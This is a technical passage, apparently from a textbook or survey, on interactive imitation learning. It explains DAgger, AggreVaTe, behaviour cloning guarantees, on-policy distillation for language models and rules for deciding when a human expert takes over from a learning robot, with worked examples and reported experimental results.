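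The expert also has to label any state the learner reaches, which is easier for a planner with a simulator than for a person. It can also be easier when the learner is a language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) uses a version of DAgger to train models that reason in text. The states are the model's own partial answers, and the expert can continue any of them. This expert is often the same model with extra information, such as an error message or a correct solution.

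In Agrawal and colleagues' method, the expert gives a probability for every possible next word, so the learner matches probabilities instead of single actions. They proved that the learner's average regret goes to zero, and it did better than standard reinforcement learning methods on science, coding and mathematics problems. They also proved that with some common measures of the mismatch between learner and expert, a small step toward a better expert can make the learner worse. For example, if the learner chooses a mediocre answer much more often than the expert does, correcting this can move some of the probability to a bad answer.

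The recovery cost also has to be small, but it is not small in the river. "Errors that cannot be undone, and asking for help" describes what guarantees remain in that case.

Finally, DAgger requires letting a partly trained policy control the robot. The proof bounds the average loss over all rounds before it picks out the best policy, so the learner's policies cannot be bad in most of a long series. But the average can stay low even if the early policies fail badly. If the policies from the first 20 of 1,000 rounds each put the robot in the river at step 61, and the later ones never do, the average cost is only 0.8 per crossing. Keeping β high in early rounds might prevent some of these falls, but whether the expert or the learner drives is chosen at random, regardless of how close the robot is to the edge.

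### The last policy may be the worst

The guarantee applies to the best policy in the sequence, or to one drawn at random from it, but many engineers use the last. Cheng and Boots analyzed value aggregation, a family of methods that includes DAgger, and showed that the last policy can perform very badly even though it has learned from the most data.

In their example, a robot starts at position 0, and its policy is a single number x that it uses as its action twice. The first action moves it to position 10x. The cost of the second action is the squared distance between that action and the position, so the expert's second action always equals the position. The best policy is x = 0, with zero cost. Suppose training begins slightly off, at x = 1. The robot moves to position 10 and the expert's label is 10, so the next policy is x = 10. That policy moves the robot to 100, and the labels 10 and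 100 average 55, so the next policy is x = 55. This moves the robot to 550, and the average of all three labels gives x = 220. The cost of a policy is 81x², which rises from 81 to about 3.9 million over these four policies. Each retraining fits the collected labels as well as possible, but the new policy moves the robot to a position where those labels no longer apply.

The first policy in this sequence is the best one. The guarantee does not ensure a good result here, even though the available policies include a perfect one, because x = 0 is perfect only for a robot that uses it from the start. At position 100, its action is 100 away from the expert's, so no fixed policy does well on the collected states and ε_N is huge.

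If the first action moves the robot to less than x instead of 10x, the sequence settles at 0. More generally, Cheng and Boots define a stability constant θ, which is larger when a small change in policy has a large effect on the states visited, and smaller when the loss curves more sharply. For θ below 1, the last policy converges, and its excess loss shrinks at least as fast as N^(2(θ−1)). This bound shrinks as 1/N at θ = 0.5, but at θ = 0.9 it is still about a quarter of its initial value after 1,000 rounds. For θ above 1, the policies can get worse without limit, as they do in the 10x example.

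Picking the best policy instead requires storing all the policies and testing them again on plenty of new data, unless every round is large. On a real bridge, that means more crossings with policies that may be bad. Cheng and Boots therefore looked for ways to make the last policy reliable. Permanently mixing in the expert helps in principle, but their condition is very demanding. With θ = 2 and T = 100, the expert would have to take more than 99% of the steps. A more practical remedy is to give the expert's own demonstrations a fixed extra weight in every round, which keeps the learner close to them. With enough weight the last policy converges, but the remaining misfit counts for somewhat more.

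### The original experiments

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and on handwriting recognition. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, the policy steered a kart at fixed speed around a track that floats in space. If the kart fell off, the game put it back in the middle of the track. The policy was a linear function of the pixels in a 25 × 19 image and chose a steering angle five times a second. A human expert supplied the correct joystick position for each image. Training ran for 20 rounds, and each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 labelled images.

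Behaviour cloning did not improve with more data, because the expert's laps were all similar and did not show how to recover from mistakes. After 20 rounds, the SMILe policy still fell off the track about twice per lap, which Ross and colleagues attributed partly to its random choices. DAgger's policy almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15, by which time the expert had labelled about 50 minutes of driving. It also steered more smoothly.

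In Super Mario Bros., the character has to get past enemies and gaps within 60 seconds, and the score is the distance covered, with a maximum of roughly 4,250 on average. The expert was a planner that could read the game's internal state and simulate the effect of each action. The cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumped well before reaching one, so its recordings never showed what to do right next to an obstacle. Policies trained by the interactive methods reached such spots themselves and learned to get free. DAgger did better than SMILe and every setting of SEARN that Ross and colleagues tried.

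They also compared schedules for β. Halving it each round gave an average distance of 3,030, only slightly more than the 2,980 reached when it dropped straight to 0. They suggest that the occasional expert action freed Mario when he was stuck, so the program collected more varied data. When β fell by only a tenth per round, learning was much slower and had not levelled off after 20 rounds.

The gains were smaller on handwriting recognition. The program read words one letter at a time and used each guess to help predict the next letter. It got 82% of letters right without using the previous letter, 83.6% when it trained with correct previous letters, and 85.5% with DAgger. SEARN did about as well when it replaced its policy completely each round, a setting that made it unstable in Mario. Ross and colleagues explain that earlier guesses are only a small part of the program's input, so its mistakes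 hardly change its later inputs.

These results fit the theory well, since DAgger helped most where the learner's actions most influenced later states. But two games and simple linear policies are a narrow test. The expert could label any state, and the kart game was designed to make recovery easy by returning a fallen kart to the middle of the track.

### When some mistakes are worse than others

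DAgger scores a policy by how often it disagrees with the expert, so it can favor a policy that ends in disaster. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give the example of driving near a cliff. If the expert goes straight once the car has left the cliff, a learner that drives off immediately can imitate the expert very easily from then on.

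The same thing can happen on the bridge. Suppose the expert labels every state in the river "straight on". A robot that falls in at step 1 disagrees with the expert once and then agrees 99 times, so its error rate is 1%, lower than the 5% of a robot that makes five harmless slips and gets across. The bound uTε still holds, since 100 × 100 × 0.01 is 100, exactly the penalty for the fall, but it doesn't rule out the fall.

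Ross and Bagnell's alternative, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), replaces the count of disagreements with the expert's cost-to-go, which is Q(s, a) from the last section. To measure it, the learner controls the robot up to a randomly chosen step and tries an action, then the expert finishes the run. The program records the state, the action and the cost that followed, adds them to all the earlier records, and trains a policy to choose actions with a low cost-to-go. An action that tips the robot into the river at step 1 now counts for 100, while a slip the expert can correct on the next step counts for 1.

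The proof follows DAgger's and shows that the extra cost is at most T times the sum of two averages, plus a mixing term that fades. The two averages are the regret and the amount by which the cost-to-go of the best available policy's actions exceeds that of the best possible actions. The bound has no separate factor u because the loss already includes the cost of each mistake. The learner can also do better than the expert if some available policy has a lower cost-to-go on the states the learner visits. DAgger is the special case in which the cost is the distance from the expert's action.

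AggreVaTe needs far more from the expert than DAgger does, because a crossing of 100 steps gives DAgger 100 labels but AggreVaTe only one record. Ross and Bagnell therefore suggest using DAgger to get a reasonable policy and AggreVaTe to refine it. AggreVaTe is also more dangerous, because in its basic version the learner tries random actions, some of which will put the robot in the river. The expert can instead estimate the cost-to-go, and even a crude estimate, such as a very high cost for going over the edge, may improve the policy.

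AggreVaTe can train a poor policy when the expert is more skilled than any policy the learner can represent. Suppose a short road to the goal runs between two cliffs, and a longer road is safe. The expert always takes the short road and never falls, so its cost-to-go there is low. No policy available to the learner can stay on that road, though some could follow the long one. AggreVaTe still trains the learner to take the short road, because it scores each action as if the expert would drive the rest of the way.

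Ross and Bagnell also describe a variant that reverses the roles. The expert drives up to the random step, then the learner tries an action and finishes the run, so the recorded cost reflects what the learner can do. They suggest it for cases where no available policy is as good as the expert. However, its guarantee is strong only relative to policies that visit nearly the same states as the expert, which excludes policies that take the long road. The learner also has to finish every run alone, so it would fall off the short road before learning that it cannot handle it.

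## Do corrections beat more demonstrations?

The expert could spend the time recording more crossings, which would be safer than labelling the states that a partly trained robot reaches. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that collecting more demonstrations compares much better with DAgger than the T²ε bound suggests.

### Cloning with the logarithmic loss

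Their main results assume realizability, meaning that the learner's set of possible policies includes the expert's. Suppose the set contains 1,000 deterministic policies, and the engineer keeps one that agrees with every action in 100 recorded crossings. A policy that would disagree with the expert somewhere in 10% of crossings has a chance of 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000, of matching all the recordings. Even with 999 such policies, the chance that any of them matches is below 3%. The engineer's policy therefore almost certainly disagrees with the expert in fewer than 10% of crossings. A crossing with a disagreement adds at most 100 to the cost, so the average extra cost is below 10.

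On a bridge twice as long, this bound doubles to 20. The older argument bounds the error rate per step, also at 10%, and multiplies it by T², which gives 1,000 even on the short bridge. Each part of that argument can be exact for some clone, but both can't be exact for the same one. For example, a clone that is wrong throughout 10% of its crossings would err on 10% of all steps, but its average extra cost would be at most 10.

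Neural networks rarely fit the recordings perfectly. Foster and colleagues therefore analyse cloning with the logarithmic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action. Adding these up over a run gives the negative logarithm of the probability of all the expert's actions in that run. A policy that gives each action 99.9% gives a whole 100-step run about 90%, so training in effect compares policies on whole runs. For a deterministic expert, the guarantee is

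J(π) ≤ J(π*) + 8R ln(2|Π|/δ)/n,

where n is the number of recorded runs, R is the largest possible total cost of a run, |Π| is the number of policies in the set, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. R is at most T when each step costs between 0 and 1, so the extra cost grows only in proportion to the horizon. Counting mistakes works about as well if the fit is perfect, but a small training error can then bring back the extra factor of T. With the logarithmic loss it does not.

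The growth is linear only if the set of policies stays about the same size as the horizon grows. This is roughly true when one policy handles every step, as in nearly all practical systems, but Forward Training learns a separate policy for each step. If each of 100 steps has its own 1,000 candidates, there are 1,000^100 combinations, and the argument above needs about 6,600 crossings instead of 100. The bound becomes quadratic again. DAgger does help in this case, because its bound has the recovery cost u in place of R.

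With a shared policy, no interactive method does better than demonstrations in general. For any horizon T and any number of runs n, Foster and colleagues constructed a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every method can have an expected extra cost of order T/n. This holds even though the recovery cost is 1 and the expert labels every step of every run. If the expert acts randomly, the number of runs needed can grow as T², even for interactive methods.

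They also found problems in which interaction helps for reasons unrelated to the horizon. In one, the expert's first move is random and follows a complicated pattern, but any first move is easy to correct at the second step. DAgger can learn this correction without learning the pattern, which cloning has to learn. In another, a state that neither of two experts ever visits reveals which one the learner is copying. A learner could identify the expert immediately by going there, but DAgger does not deliberately visit that state.

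Foster and colleagues tested their theory on Walker2d, a simulated walking figure, and on the Atari game BeamRider, with runs of 50 to 500 steps. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's average total was the same for every run length. Under their theory, run length should then make no difference. On Walker2d, the gap between clone and expert hardly changed with run length. On BeamRider, it shrank slightly as runs got longer, perhaps because longer runs contain more data.

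These conditions were favourable because the clone had the same network architecture as the expert, so it could represent the expert's policy, and because Spencer and colleagues had already found that plain cloning nearly matches the expert on Walker2d. When Foster and colleagues trained a small language model to close brackets in the right order, the gap did grow with sequence length, because longer sequences require a more complex policy. The guarantee also depends on exact agreement with the expert, so small errors in steering angles could still grow exponentially.

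### Paying for each label

Foster and colleagues count runs, so a run with 100 labels counts the same as a run with one label. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labelled states instead, which changes the result. Their algorithm, Stagger, runs the current policy, picks one state at random from the run and queries the expert for the right action there. It then updates the policy before starting a new run.

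Labelling a whole run is wasteful because its states have a lot in common. If the robot spends 40 steps on the strip of planks, the second "steer right" adds little to the first. After N labels, Stagger returns one of its N policies at random, with an extra cost of at most

uT(ln|Π| + 2 ln(1/δ))/N.

On the bridge, 10,000 labels cover 100 complete crossings for cloning, or one label from each of 10,000 crossings for Stagger. With 1,000 candidate policies, and ignoring constants and confidence terms, the bound for cloning is 6.9. The bound for Stagger is 0.07 on the strip of planks, where u = 1, and 6.9 in the river, where u = 100.

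A label on request probably takes more effort than one recorded while driving, by a factor of C. Stagger then has the better guarantee if C is well below R/u, which is 100 on the planks but only 1 in the river. The gap can appear in actual losses, not just in the upper bounds. In Foster and colleagues' two-state problem, N labels make up N/T recorded runs, so cloning can lose on the order of T²/N, while Stagger loses at most on the order of T/N.

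However, Li and Zhang do not count the cost of the learner's own runs. In the example, Stagger needs 10,000 crossings by partly trained policies, which on a real bridge could easily cost more than the labels.

One experiment compared Stagger with behavior cloning on four simulated robot tasks, using runs of 1,000 steps. With half as many labels, Stagger matched or beat behavior cloning on several tasks. Its advantage was smaller on the easier tasks, Ant and Hopper. All four tasks have continuous actions, which the theory does not cover.

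Li and Zhang also combined the two kinds of data. Their Warm-Stagger starts from policies that agree with a set of recorded runs, then asks the expert for labels one at a time. They illustrate the benefit with a car driving along the edge of a cliff, where a wrong action is fatal. The car occasionally drifts onto a safe slope, where a wrong action takes it to a rest area that the expert never visits. A driver cloned from the recordings gets stuck there because no recording shows how to leave. Stagger keeps falling off the cliff before it has seen much of the edge. Warm-Stagger learns to drive along the edge from the recordings and needs only a few queries to learn how to leave the rest area.

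In this example, cloning can still do badly with a number of recorded runs proportional to the number of states, S, and Stagger can still do badly with a number of queries proportional to S × T. Warm-Stagger matches the expert with roughly S/T recorded runs and a constant number of queries. In a simulated version with 200 edge states, 800 recorded actions were enough for Warm-Stagger to learn much more efficiently than either method alone. With only 200 recorded actions, it still had to explore the edge itself. Combining the two methods is sensible for safety because the expert can demonstrate what to do where mistakes are fatal, leaving the learner to explore the other states.

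On the simulated robots, Warm-Stagger did about as well as Stagger when both kinds of label cost the same. When a query cost twice as much as a recorded action, Warm-Stagger did better than both other methods on all four tasks, given a suitable share of recordings.

### The same number of labels

DAgger usually collects more labels than cloning, so it may score better only because it has more data. Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026), in *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, separated the effect of corrections from the effect of more data. They trained a robot arm to push objects aside until it could grasp a target, using a simulated expert that chose among 16 pushing motions. The table gives success rates on 511 new simulated scenes.

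| Where the labelled states came from | Labels | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's runs | 26,373 | 66.7% |
| Learner's runs | 26,373 | 87.8% |
| Expert's runs | 111,555 | 78.8% |
| Expert's runs, then three rounds of DAgger | 111,555 | 90.7% |

Training on states the learner visited, rather than only those the expert visited, raised success by 21 percentage points, while four times as much expert data raised it by 12. Most of DAgger's improvement came in its first round, which brought success to 87.1% with 57,125 labels. After all three rounds, the arm pushed objects out of the workspace in 7.2% of scenes, compared with 15.3% under the policy cloned from 26,373 labels.

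The comparison at 26,373 labels makes the learner's runs look somewhat better than they should, because it leaves out the work of training a learner to produce them. Boyalakuntla and colleagues don't state which learner they used, and a later one would have visited more useful states. Their expert was a program, so labeling took little effort, and failed pushes in simulation did no damage.

### When the expert sees more than the learner

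The simulated expert knew the position of every object, while the arm often blocked the learner's view. This kind of gap can make correct labels misleading. Suppose the bridge has a hole in the middle and rotten planks on one side of it, sometimes the left and sometimes the right. The expert can see the rot, but the robot's camera shows only the hole. The expert's label for the same image is therefore "steer left" half the time and "steer right" the other half. A policy trained on squared distance learns the average and drives straight into the hole. One trained on the logarithmic loss picks a side at random and is wrong half the time.

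More labels do not help, whether they come from the expert's runs or the learner's, because the picture does not show which action is right. The robot's best action may be to stop and test the planks, but the expert does not need to test them and so never suggests it. Boyalakuntla and colleagues, citing Kim and colleagues, describe this as a failure of realizability. The guarantee for cloning with the logarithmic loss then no longer applies as stated.

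One remedy is to give the learner more information. Boyalakuntla and colleagues gave it a memory of earlier views and a forecast of how the objects would move, which the expert made before the arm blocked the camera. Removing the memory lowered the success rate from 90.7% to 85.8%. The expert, which had complete information, succeeded in 96.7% of scenes.

### Adding noise to demonstrations

Noise injection disturbs the expert's commands but records the intended actions, so the data include recoveries without the learner taking control. The right amount of noise is hard to choose. It must be large enough to bring the robot close to danger, but not so large that it causes an accident or takes the robot to places the learner will never reach.

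DART, a 2017 method by Laskey and colleagues, bases the noise on the learner's errors. As *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* describes it, the program compares the learner's action with the expert's at each step of the disturbed runs. It averages the products of these errors into a matrix Σ, which determines the shape of the noise. If the learner errs more in steering than in speed, for example, the noise disturbs the steering more. The covariance of the noise is

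αΣ/(T tr Σ).

Here tr Σ is the sum of the diagonal entries of Σ, and α is a guess at the final policy's total squared error over a run. If steering is the only action and α is 400 square degrees over 100 steps, the noise has a variance of 4, so a typical disturbance is 2 degrees. If the guess is wrong, the expert has to drive again with different noise.

Policy-Calibrated DAgger lets the expert control the robot without added noise, then adds noise to the recordings afterwards. It estimates the policy's error from the recordings and from simulated runs that blend the policy's actions with the expert's. It then shifts recorded states by noise of that size and labels each shifted state with a computed smooth path back to the expert's path. This requires a reliable way to connect nearby states. It also still requires some interaction, because the recordings come from moments when the expert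 took over from the policy.

The tests used a scripted expert and simulated arms in narrow, cluttered spaces. On a flat, three-jointed arm, cloning succeeded 68.0% of the time. Five rounds of expert takeovers raised this to 87.3%, or 89.3% with the calibrated noise. Averaged over the rounds, the calibrated noise added 2.8 percentage points, about as much as the best fixed level found by trying several. By the fifth round, the largest fixed levels did worse than no noise.

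In a realistic simulation of an arm reaching for an engine lever, cloning succeeded 58.0% of the time, and one round of takeovers made almost no difference. Most failures were collisions within the first second, which left the expert little to correct. Adding noise to the same takeovers raised success to 68.8% (with a standard error of about 4 points), so noise can make a few corrections more useful. But small disturbances around an expert's path are unlikely to reproduce every mistake a learner makes, such as Mario getting stuck against an obstacle.

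### Language models that correct language models

For a language model, the state is all the text so far, and an action is the next token (a word or part of a word). For an agent that uses tools, an action can be a whole turn, such as a command and the reasoning behind it. The learner is typically a small model and the expert is a stronger one, so labels require computing time but no human attention.

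In on-policy distillation, the learner writes an answer and the expert computes the probability it would have given each token. The penalty for a token is the natural logarithm of the learner's probability minus that of the expert's. If the learner gave a token a probability of 50% and the expert gave it 5%, the penalty is ln 10, or about 2.3.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), which names DAgger as an inspiration, compares on-policy distillation with training on more demonstrations. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 60% on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, after training on 400,000 prompts with answers from a stronger model. On-policy distillation with about 77,000 prompts then raised its score to 70%. The lab extrapolated that reaching 70% with demonstrations alone would have required about 2 million prompts in total and 9 to 30 times as much computation.

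But the expert scores each token based on the learner's earlier text, including its mistakes. In one example from the lab, the learner treats a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The tokens that lead to this error receive a high penalty, but the wrong final answer does not, because it follows from the text before it. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) cites evidence that an expert's guidance becomes less reliable as the learner's text moves away from what the expert would write. This resembles the problem of recovery cost, and *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) explicitly connects the two.

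Labelling more tokens does not necessarily help. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that labelling longer stretches of text brings diminishing returns, and that much of what a model learns at some positions carries over to others. *Dense Is Not Enough* (2026) criticises the standard method for weighting every token equally, even though some labels are more useful than others and the learner cannot yet learn from some of them.

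Agents that work over many turns drift further from the expert. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, studied models that fix software bugs. They took a learner trained on an expert's demonstrations and measured how much the history of its run differed from the expert's on the same problem. The difference dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept growing.

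Their remedy was to let the learner start each task and have a stronger model, the expert, take over at a random turn and finish it. In DAgger, the expert would suggest a single action at each turn, which makes it hard to check whether the advice would have worked. Here the expert completes the task, so the researchers could keep only runs whose fix passed the software's tests. They trained the learner only on the expert's turns. The method lacks DAgger's no-regret guarantee because the expert's actions determine many of the states in the training data.

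A 32-billion-parameter learner started at 31.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Training on 3,000 full demonstrations raised its score to 36.0%, while 961 demonstrations plus 961 corrected runs raised it to 39.0%. The best result, 40.0%, came from 2,000 demonstrations and the same 961 corrected runs. When the learner also trained on its own turns in the corrected runs, it scored only 31.8%, even though every run had ended in a successful fix.

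*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stayed closer to the original algorithm, choosing randomly between the learner and the expert at every turn. Trained this way, a 4-billion-parameter learner solved 27.3% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 22.9% after training on demonstrations and 23.4% after on-policy distillation. For an 8-billion-parameter learner, the figures were 29.8%, 23.4% and 26.2%.

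The random takeovers helped most early in training, when a weak learner on its own often fails before it reaches any state worth labelling. After about 3,000 training samples, the smaller learner solved 20% of a 100-task subset with takeovers, compared with 13% with on-policy distillation. With more data, the takeover version reached 26%, while training on demonstrations peaked at 20% and then fell to 19% as more were added.

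Both studies of software agents aimed to make the agents more skilled, not safer. The agents worked on isolated copies of the software, so a harmful command wasted little more than computing time. The expert took over at random turns, whether or not the learner was about to do damage. The researchers sorted the failures into categories such as wrong fixes, syntax errors and endless loops, but no category covered whether the agent broke anything else.

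## Who decides when the expert takes over

In the software-agent experiments, the expert took over at random turns. A robot on a bridge needs better timing, because a takeover ten steps too late may follow a fall. The gate is the rule that decides at each step whether the learner or the expert is in control. Write g(s) = 1 if the expert controls the robot in state s, and g(s) = 0 if the learner does. The robot then carries out the action

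g(s)π*(s) + (1 − g(s))π(s),

where π* is the expert's policy and π the learner's. DAgger's gate is a coin toss: g is 1 with probability β, whatever the state. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, treat DAgger and its relatives as one training loop with different gates. They object that the coin toss ignores what the learner is about to do. With β = 0.1, an action that steers the robot off the bridge goes through nine times out of ten.

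Later methods replace the random choice between expert and learner with a judgement about the state. A person makes that judgement in human-gated methods, and the learner's own system makes it in robot-gated methods.

### The human decides

In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) let the human decide when to take over, partly because people label badly when their actions aren't carried out. A driver normally turns the wheel, sees how the car responds and adjusts. When DAgger executes only the learner's actions (β = 0), the driver's steering has no effect and so provides no such feedback. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, make the same criticism of DAgger and add that constant labelling soon exhausts a person.

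With β between 0 and 1, the human's steering takes effect on only some steps, which feels like a delay. People change how they drive in response and may overcorrect, as pilots sometimes do when they set an aircraft oscillating. The learner then copies the distorted steering. Switching between the human and the policy can also destabilise a system that either could keep stable alone. A larger β gives the human more control, but at β = 1 the method becomes behaviour cloning. Kelly and colleagues doubt that a satisfactory value always exists. They were also concerned about safety, because DAgger puts a half-trained policy in control of a real machine.

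In HG-DAgger (Human-Gated DAgger), the learner drives until the human sees that it has entered an unsafe region. The human then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control. Formally, g(s) = 1 whenever s lies outside the set of states the human considers safe. The system records training pairs only while the human is in control. If the learner drives for 60 steps and the human then needs 8 steps to bring it back to safety, the training data grow by 8 pairs, whereas DAgger would require a label at every step.

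Those 8 labels are probably good, because the human was actually controlling the robot. But the steps on which the robot drifted stay unlabelled, and DAgger's guarantee does not carry over directly, because the human's steering determines most of the recorded states.

HG-DAgger also produces a warning signal. The learner is an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained on the same task, whose outputs should be similar in familiar states and tend to vary more in unfamiliar ones. "Doubt" is the length of the vector of these variances, with one variance for each component of the action, such as steering and speed. The system logs the doubt at every takeover and sets a threshold at the mean of the last quarter of the log, so after 40 takeovers it averages the last 10 values. Later values are more relevant because they come from policies closer to the final one. The threshold is meant to show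 where the finished policy can be trusted, and it does not affect who drives during training.

The car had to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road, with one about every 30 metres in a randomly chosen lane. Kelly and colleagues first cloned a policy from 10,000 labels by a human driver. They then refined it separately with HG-DAgger, DAgger and further behaviour cloning, each over five rounds of 2,000 labels. HG-DAgger's last round had fewer labels because the policy no longer needed the human to intervene often enough. In simulation, collision and road departure rates fell faster and more steadily with HG-DAgger than with the other two methods. DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when β was low and the human's steering rarely took effect, which fits the explanation about labels.

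The doubt threshold separated safe from risky starting states fairly well. When the simulated car started in states below the threshold, it had 0.6 collisions and 0.6 road departures per kilometre. When it started in otherwise similar states above the threshold, it had 7.5 collisions and 12.1 road departures per kilometre.

Kelly and colleagues also trained and tested policies on a real car, with simulated obstacles and a safety driver on board. Over roughly a kilometre each, the cloned policy had one collision and six road departures, DAgger's had one of each, and HG-DAgger's had none. They caution that this is too little driving to be conclusive. HG-DAgger's steering angles were also closer to the human's.

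A human gate requires somebody to watch the whole time, as the safety driver does. Kelly and colleagues exclude tasks in which a person cannot recognise danger and react quickly (see "Late, mistaken and tired overseers"). One person can hardly watch a whole fleet of delivery robots this way, which is the main argument for having the robot request help.

### Disagreement and doubt

Two places on the bridge are hard for a robot-gated method. The first is the narrowest point, which the robot has crossed hundreds of times but where drifting a few centimetres puts a wheel over the edge. The second is a wide landing, newly painted red. The robot has never seen a red floor, but steering errors there do no harm. A good gate would call the human at the narrow point if the robot's steering is at all unreliable, and let the robot keep driving on the landing.

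Zhang and Cho's SafeDAgger uses a second network, the safety policy, to predict when the learner will disagree with the expert. The safety policy takes the same camera image as the learner and estimates whether the squared distance between the learner's action and the expert's exceeds a threshold τ. If so, the expert drives and the system adds the state to the training data. Otherwise the learner drives and no one has to label the state. After each round, the system retrains the safety policy for the new learner.

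In a car-racing simulator with a program as the expert, SafeDAgger needed far fewer queries than DAgger, and its policy completed more laps without a crash. Zhang and Cho hoped that telling safe from unsafe states would be easier than learning to steer. However, the safety policy is first trained on states that the expert visited, so on the bridge it would start with little data from near the edge. The distance in their experiments also covered steering but not braking.

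Even a gate that predicts disagreement perfectly can miss necessary takeovers and trigger unnecessary ones. Suppose τ corresponds to 5 degrees. At the narrow point, a 2-degree difference from the expert can make the learner fall without triggering a takeover. On the landing, the learner may pass a puddle on the left and the expert on the right, so the gate triggers a takeover although either way is safe.

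SafeDAgger can also switch back and forth between expert and learner, because one state may be just above the threshold and the next below it. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses different conditions for calling the human and for handing control back, which makes takeovers fewer and longer. The paper reports an average of 60% fewer switches than SafeDAgger across three simulated tasks. On a real robot handling fabric, it again reports 60% fewer switches, along with a 60% higher success rate for the trained policy. The gate still measures disagreement, so it has the same problem at both places on the bridge.

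Menda and colleagues argued that no single τ works everywhere, because a threshold strict enough for the edge wastes the expert's time in the middle, and a looser one is unsafe at the edge. Their EnsembleDAgger lets the learner act only if its mean action is close to the expert's and the variance across its ensemble is below a second threshold. The variance is a rough measure of danger because experts avoid dangerous states, so those states should be rare in the training data and the networks should disagree there.

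An experiment on a simulated pendulum compared the regions where each test alone would let the learner act, with thresholds set to make the regions the same size. The variance test let the learner act in states near the training data. The disagreement test also let it act in scattered states where it happened to agree with the expert. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the variance test alone produced a better policy than the disagreement test alone at the same level of safety, and combining the tests worked better than using either one.

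EnsembleDAgger treats high variance among the ensemble's predicted actions as a sign of danger, because experts tend to avoid dangerous states and the training data therefore contain few of them. This reasoning fails when the expert can't avoid the danger. If every route crosses a narrow bridge, the training data contain many crossings, and the variance there is low even though a mistake would be dangerous. A harmless but unfamiliar state, such as a red landing, may produce high variance and a needless takeover. When the variance is low, EnsembleDAgger also needs the expert's action to test whether the novice disagrees with it, so a human expert would have to keep steering in familiar states just to find out whether a takeover was needed.

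### Novelty, risk and the human's time

In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) addressed these narrow points, which they call bottlenecks. Their example is a robot bringing a fork close to somebody's mouth. ThriftyDAgger hands control to the human if a state is novel, as measured by ensemble variance, or risky, meaning that the robot seems unlikely to finish its task from there.

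To estimate risk, the system trains a network Q(s, a) on transitions from the runs. Its target is 1 in a goal state. Elsewhere it is γQ(s′, π(s′)), where s′ is the next state and γ a discount factor just below 1. Q therefore approximates the chance that the robot reaches the goal on its own, reduced for every step it still has to go, and

Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a).

If the robot tends to fall at the narrow point, Q is low there and the gate calls the human, however familiar the planks are. This is a real improvement over measuring doubt. But because Q is discounted, the estimated risk also rises with distance from the goal. With γ = 0.99, a robot that is certain to succeed in 95 steps has a risk of 0.62, while one that is 5 steps from the end with an even chance of falling has a risk of 0.52. A discount factor closer to 1 reduces this distortion. The network also has to learn from failures,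 which on a real bridge are falls.

The red landing remains a problem because a novel state triggers a takeover whatever its estimated risk. This is a sensible precaution, since the risk network is unreliable on states unlike its training data, but it takes some of the human's time.

The user sets one number, α, the share of steps on which the robot should ask for help. The risk threshold is the (1 − α)-quantile of the risks in all the states the robot has visited. With α = 0.01 and 10,000 visited states, about 100 states have a risk above the threshold. The novelty threshold is set in the same way. The rule for handing back control is stricter. The risk must be below the median for the visited states, and the learner's action must be closer to the human's than it is on average in the states where the human has been in control. A robot whose risk has just fallen below the threshold therefore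 stays under human control until the risk is well below it.

The reason for preferring long takeovers is a formula for the burden on the human,

B = C(L + I),

where C is the expected number of takeovers per run, L the time lost in switching to the human and back, and I the number of actions the human takes in each takeover. L is in steps. If L = 10, four takeovers of 5 steps each cost 4 × 15 = 60. One takeover of 40 steps costs 50, even though the human drives for twice as long in total.

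In a simulated task, a robot had to grasp a ring and thread it over a peg. During training, SafeDAgger handed control to the human 3.9 times per successful run, for 20 human actions in all, while ThriftyDAgger did so 0.9 times, for 44 actions. By the formula, ThriftyDAgger burdens the human less than SafeDAgger only if each switch takes more than about 8 steps.

After training, the ThriftyDAgger policy succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger, 48 for LazyDAgger and 24 for both SafeDAgger and behaviour cloning. Without either the risk test or the novelty test, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 49. Hoque and colleagues conclude that its requests were at least as informative as takeovers chosen by a human. They may be right, but ThriftyDAgger also collected about twice as many human actions per successful run as HG-DAgger, and the extra labels could explain part of its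 lead.

When the human could still help after training, ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger succeeded in all 20 attempts, SafeDAgger in 17 and LazyDAgger in 11. Without help, LazyDAgger's policy succeeded twice as often as SafeDAgger's, so a gate that produces a better policy may still be a worse safeguard in use.

Ten people then each supervised three simulated robots doing the ring task. Under the robot-gated methods, they played a card-matching game until a robot signaled for help. Under HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots and did not play. Each session lasted 350 steps. The table shows averages.

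| Gate | Takeovers | Human actions | Tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

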